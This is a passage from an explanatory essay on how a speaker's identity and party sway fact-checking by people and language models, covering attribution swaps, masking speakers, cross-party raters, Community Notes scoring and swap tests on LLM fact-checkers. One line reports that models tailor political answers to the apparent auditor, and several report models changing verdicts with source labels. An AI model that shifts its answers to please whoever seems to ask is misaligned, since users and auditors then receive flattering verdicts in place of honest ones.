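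In this attribution swap, the speaker is the fact-checker rather than the politician. Accuracy gives little reason for the division over Grok. On the 100 posts that professionals rated, Grok agreed with them 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent. But participants could not have known those figures, and might reasonably have wondered whether Musk's politics influenced Grok. Grok and Perplexity also differ in ownership, style and fame, so the comparison cannot show that political match alone made the difference. Showing that would require varying a model's apparent politics while keeping its fact-check the same.

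People who choose a bot by its politics may also get a different verdict. When both bots rated the same post, they gave the same rating in 52.6 percent of cases. In 13.6 percent, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. The remaining cases were milder disagreements.

In an experiment described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), 1,450 Republicans saw invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. The researcher randomly varied whether each post carried a fact-check, the type of fact-check, and the account's name, picture and popularity. According to the headline, AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts. Lower engagement does not necessarily mean changed beliefs, since people may decline to share a post they still agree with. But the participants were judging statements by a president of their own party,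 and loyalty to him should have made corrections hardest to accept.

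## What reduces the influence of the speaker on the verdict?

The most direct remedy is to hide the speaker's name from whoever gives the verdict. In Woon's experiment, the party gap was about half as large among participants who were not shown the speaker as among those who were, and both groups were about equally good at telling true claims from false ones. But some claims cannot be checked without knowing who made them.

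### Which claims can people check without a name?

*AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web, gives the example "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated." A checker needs to know when someone said this, because the figure was changing, but not who said it. Hiding the speaker's identity therefore doesn't make the claim harder to check, as long as the date is kept.

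A checker who sees "I cut taxes every year I was governor" without the speaker's name doesn't know which state's tax laws to look up, or for which years. Suppose the speaker governed Ohio from 2015 to 2018. The claim could become "Ohio cut taxes every year from 2015 to 2018", which gives the place and dates without the speaker's name or party. But it no longer says that the governor cut the taxes. If the legislature passed the cuts over the governor's veto, the new claim would be true even though the original was false. "Ohio's governor signed a tax cut every year from 2015 to 2018" is closer to what the speaker said.

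The rule in *Molecular Facts* (2024) for this kind of rewriting is to pin down a single meaning while adding as little information as possible. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tests whether a rewritten claim has lost too much by comparing the verdicts with and without the missing context. The claim needed its state and dates if removing them changes the verdict, but a verdict that changes only when the name and party are restored probably reflects the checker's opinion of the speaker.

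Even a careful rewrite to hide the speaker leaves clues. If a claim is about Ohio, anyone who knows the state's politics can work out who governed in the years it covers. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, had people sort sentences from presidential debates by whether they were worth checking. One training example, "I was Governor of Georgia for four years", identifies Jimmy Carter without naming him. The sorters saw each sentence alone and asked for the preceding ones only about 14 percent of the time, so most sentences were clear enough without context, at least for that task.

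In the test suggested for PolitiFact, editors would vote from a masked copy of the reporter's file. That copy could omit even the state's name, saying that "the state cut taxes in each of the governor's four years" and listing the laws without it.

Hiding the speaker does the most harm when other evidence is scarce. When researchers masked the names in claims that Qwen3-14B was judging from memory, the model accepted far fewer of the true claims. Loi argues that ignoring the source is a policy that needs defending. Ignoring the source suits claims that a checker can verify directly, but when the checker has to rely on someone's word, that person's position and motives are evidence.

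### Does looking at evidence reduce partisan differences?

Under Bayes' rule, a speaker's reputation should matter little when the evidence is strong. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether evidence brings the judgements of liberals and conservatives closer together. They collected 374 news articles and analysed 368 of them. Mechanical Turk workers rated how misleading each article was on a scale from 1 to 7.

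The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three procedures. Some only opened the article and rated it. Others first had to search for evidence and paste in a link to the best they found. A third group reviewed up to four links that the searchers had found, including the most popular among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each article got 18 ratings from each political group under each procedure.

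The table gives correlations between sets of ratings. It also shows how many workers' ratings the researchers had to average to predict a journalist's rating as well as other journalists' ratings did.

| | No research | Searched | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals with conservatives, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Liberals with conservatives, political articles | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
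| One worker with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

Both kinds of research reduced partisan disagreement, especially on political articles. The political row covers 109 articles from one of the study's two collections; in the other, agreement hardly changed. Reviewing links brought the two sides closest together overall, but searching produced better group verdicts. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same few links make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel.

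Some of the benefit of searching may come from differences in who completed the qualifying stage. Only 28 percent of the people assigned to search passed it, compared with 41 percent of those assigned to no research, so the searchers who passed may have been more diligent from the start. This is less likely to explain the results for people who reviewed links, since 39 percent of them passed.

Correlation also misses a constant bias. If conservatives rated every article one point more misleading than liberals did, the correlation would still be perfect, because the two sets of ratings would rise and fall together. Resnick and colleagues also measured accuracy by agreement with four journalists, whose ratings were closer to those of liberals, so they could not tell whether liberals judged better or shared the journalists' outlook.

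Workers earned $1 per article if they did research and 50 cents if they did not. Four workers who did research, or eight who did not, could match one journalist, so a good verdict would cost $4 either way. The paper's discussion instead gives eleven workers and $5.50 for the group that did no research. Research also takes time, and the workers rated the articles weeks or months after publication, when more evidence was available than on the first day.

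The experiment did not vary the speaker's name, so it shows that evidence narrows partisan disagreement in general, but not how much evidence reduces the speaker's influence. A curated set of fact-checks gives language models evidence in a similar way, but it also passes on any bias in the fact-checkers' ratings.

### Does it help to mix raters from different parties?

*Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians* (Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues, 2023) tested raters in Argentina on 20 statements by politicians, each shown with the politician's name, office and the approximate date. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, had rated half of the statements true and half false. Each of the country's two main political camps had made five of the true statements and five of the false ones, so neither camp's statements were more likely to be true.

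In the first experiment, 180 people judged the statements alone and got about 12 right. Ten statements came from each side, and people called about three more of their own side's statements true than of the other side's. Some then worked with a partner from the other party, some worked with a partner from their own, and the rest did an unrelated task. Partners saw each other's answers and had a minute to discuss each disagreement. Everyone then judged the statements again in private.

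Talking to someone from the opposing party cut participants' partisan bias roughly in half. It also improved their accuracy more than simply answering again did, while talking to someone from their own party brought no such benefit. Participants became better at telling true statements from false ones, without becoming more or less ready to believe politicians overall.

The second experiment was cheaper to run, and its 240 participants worked alone. Before judging the statements a second time, two-thirds of them saw the majority answers from one party's supporters in the first experiment, without being told which party. The rest saw no answers. Seeing opponents' answers again reduced bias and raised accuracy. Seeing co-partisans' answers increased bias and left people less accurate than those who saw none. The two groups that saw answers changed about the same number of their own, so the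 benefit of seeing opponents' answers came from which answers people changed.

Large groups who had seen opponents' answers got about 17 of the 20 statements right by majority vote. However, Espina Mairal and colleagues recruited only people with clear party loyalties, mostly through university mailing lists. The method may also work less well if one party's politicians really are less accurate, because seeing the other side's answers could then weaken a justified suspicion of them.

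People from different parties can work together without being told each other's party. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, asked 432 Americans to write corrective notes on political posts, first alone and then in pairs. Experts rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10. The joint notes scored 0.76 points higher than the individual ones when partners did not know each other's party, but only 0.16 higher when they did. The difference appeared in both same-party and mixed pairs.

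Mixed pairs did better only on Republicans' posts, where their notes improved by 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. Some of the overall improvement may come from having a second try, since everyone wrote alone first, but a second try cannot explain the difference between pairs who knew each other's party and pairs who did not.

### How does Community Notes require agreement across sides?

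To apply its rule that a published note needs support from contributors with different points of view, X uses a program that works out how much of the support comes from one side. With two equally strong sides, and leaving out differences in how generous individual raters are, the formula is:

share of a side that finds the note helpful = baseline + note's score ± note's lean

The lean is added for one side and subtracted for the other. Suppose the baseline is 0.30, and 90 percent of side A but only 10 percent of side B find a note helpful. Then 0.90 = 0.30 + score + lean, and 0.10 = 0.30 + score − lean. The solution is a score of 0.20 and a lean of 0.40. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method, set the threshold for publication at a score of 0.40. With invented figures, three notes might do as follows:

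| Note | Side A: helpful | Side B: helpful | All raters | Score | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82% | 0.20 | No |
| Contested | 57 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 73% | 0.375 | No |
| Agreed | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75% | 0.45 | Yes |

The one-sided note has the most support overall, but it fails because nearly all of that support comes from side A. Another thousand votes from side A in the same proportion would not change its score in this example.

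The real program has no data on anyone's party. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that it infers viewpoints from whatever best accounts for differences in how people vote. Chuai and colleagues report that it penalizes large scores five times as heavily as large leans, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible, rather than to a higher score. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes an additional check that blocks any note with a lean of 0.5 or more in either direction.

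The rule stops a speaker's opponents from publishing a correction on their own, but it also lets the speaker's supporters block an accurate one, so the contested note in the table could be correct. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites a report that users never saw 74 percent of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. It also cites research finding that accurate notes on the most polarising subjects are the least likely to appear.

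Most notes never appear. Of 437,396 notes that Chuai and colleagues examined, X displayed 10 percent at some point. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that 88.5 percent of notes remained at "needs more ratings", in some cases because fewer than five people had rated them. Disagreement among raters therefore only partly explains why notes don't appear. Wack and Warren studied posts that users had asked Grok to check. Of the posts about politics and government, 20.2 percent had a proposed note and 2.7 percent had a displayed one. Even among those judged inaccurate, only 5.5 percent had a displayed note.

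Organised groups can also exploit the power to block notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim was rated helpful within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though other raters may have contributed.

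### Could developers test for speaker bias before release?

Developers of automated fact-checkers could run attribution swaps before each release, much as they already test accuracy. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. They gave models 1,584 claims with evidence from websites, each marked with a label such as "high" or "low" trust, then swapped the high and low labels and left the evidence unchanged.

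In their view, the labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but not its verdict. The models' confidence and requests for evidence nearly always moved in the intended direction. But the swap also changed 4 to 23 percent of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to half of those from another fact-checking model. The models always chose their most probable answer, so random variation did not cause these changes.

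After further training as a fact-checker, the larger Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 15.0 percent of cases in swap tests, up from 10.5 percent, while its accuracy hardly moved. The training did not directly reward following the source labels, but every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model could have learned to associate such sources with falsehood. Accuracy scores alone would have missed this change, so developers should repeat swap tests whenever they retrain a model.

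A test for party bias could attribute the same claims to invented Democrats and Republicans. With 1,000 claims, each rated once under each party's name, the test would need only 2,000 answers. If 5 percent of a model's verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated, chance would typically move the net difference between the parties by about 0.7 percentage points, so a real difference of two points would usually be detectable. Finding fresh claims for each release would take more work than running the test.

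Testers should also vary the apparent user's politics separately from the speaker's, because *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

Finding a bias does not remove it. Su and colleagues tried stating the rule about labels in the prompt, but this raised the share of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, in one case from 8.9 to 20.0 percent. Most of the extra changes were to or from "not enough evidence", probably because the same prompt advised caution when all the sources were poor. (Warning prompts had also given mixed results against exaggerated party differences.)

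Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the swapped ones, keeping the correct verdict the same. In their main test, this reduced the share of the smaller model's verdicts that changed from 8.9 to 7.8 percent without lowering accuracy, but it had no detectable effect on the larger model. Like entity-bias training, it seems to weaken a shortcut without eliminating it. No one has shown that it works on politicians' names.

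### Do written rules for judging sources help?

In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (October 2026), Chen, He and Li gave a fact-checking agent written instructions based on the guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). A language model turned the guidelines into ten short reference files, and the agent loads the ones it considers relevant at each step. One file ranks sources in four tiers of reliability. Another, meant to prevent confirmation bias, requires the agent to search for evidence against its current view and to check itself before giving a verdict.

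On 491 claims, the instructions raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model, though the smallest gain was not statistically reliable. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 74.8 percent, while the cost per claim rose from about 1 cent to 7 cents. Giving the agent AFP's original guidelines instead added only 0.4 points, so most of the benefit came from turning general principles into specific steps.

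In one example, the agent checked a claim that Amy Coney Barrett, at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing, had credited her seven children for her ability to answer stupid questions without notes. Without the instructions, the agent accepted the claim because Barrett had held up a blank notepad. With the instructions, it searched for the quotation separately, found no source and correctly rejected the claim.

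The instructions could also make the agent too strict. It would not confirm that 52 percent of Nigerians lived in urban areas, although the dataset rated the claim as supported. It had found the figure in a speech by Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, but required supporting statistics. That was a mistake by the dataset's standard, but a checker should not take a president's word for a number if it is to avoid relying on the speaker's office.

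Chen and colleagues did not measure the effect of the speaker's party or test the source ranking separately from the other files. The instructions against confirmation bias may have contributed little. When Bakke and Heggelund asked a different system to write a balanced imaginary fact-check before searching, it scored 0.522, compared with 0.518 under its usual instructions.

An explicit ranking makes a source heuristic visible but does not remove it. People can read the ranking, object to it and require the agent to apply it equally to both parties. Loi favours open rules of this kind and recommends judging a source separately from the strength of an argument. A fact-checker would then ask separately whether a politician said something, how reliable the politician is and what the other evidence shows.

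The label experiment shows how hard it is to separate those questions. When the labels mark all of a model's good sources as unreliable, changing the verdict to "not enough evidence" is defensible. Changing it from "supported" to "refuted" is harder to justify, because the evidence still supports the claim. Such reversals made up 13 to 40 percent of the changed verdicts in the main test, and training on swapped labels did not reduce them. Reliability labels can also be wrong or out of date, and an agent that consistently follows a mistaken ranking will repeat the mistake on every claim the ranking affects.
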